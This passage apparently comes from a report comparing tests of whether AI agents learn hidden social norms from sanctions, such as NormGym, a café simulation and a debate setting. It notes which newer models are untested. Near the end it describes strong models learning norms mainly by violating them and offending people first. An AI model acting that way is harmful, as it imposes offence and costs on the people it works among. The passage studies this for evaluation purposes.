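The studies also score copying differently. An agent in the café could copy the pauses and still get full marks, as long as it broke no rule and finished within 100 steps. Wynn and colleagues count copying a quirk as an error in itself. If they had scored only norm-following, some of the systems that copied the quirks would have looked successful.

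The two tests suggest that a strong model can usually ignore one irrelevant habit when sanctions are immediate and unambiguous, and that weaker models often can't ignore several when sanctions are vague. Nobody has tested a strong model with several habits and vague sanctions, conditions closer to those in an ordinary workplace. To do so, researchers could add several habits from the same family as the rule to NormGym, include rules the model hasn't mastered, and record what the model copies as well as whether it succeeds.

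Both communities are also simpler than real ones, because their members don't need sanctions to follow the rules. The café's agents are scripted never to make forbidden moves, and the debaters have the norm in their instructions. The behaviour would continue without sanctions, so it would fail Anagnou and Salge's test for a norm. The café and debate tests measure whether a newcomer can recognise a rule from sanctions, but not whether it could recognise that a community had stopped caring about one.

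### Models without a test

The newest models in NormGym are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 has been tested only on LoSoNA, which involves no sanctions, so a model could do well by copying every repeated habit. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on learning hidden norms from sanctions.

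Newer models might do considerably better. Results can vary a lot between models, and Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the café. The findings in *Reading the Room* are an especially poor guide to today's strongest models, because the newcomer and most of its editors were small models. Whether newer models would learn more from watching others is harder to predict. In NormGym, even the strongest models learned mainly from their own violations, and an agent that learns this way has to break a norm and offend people before it learns the norm.
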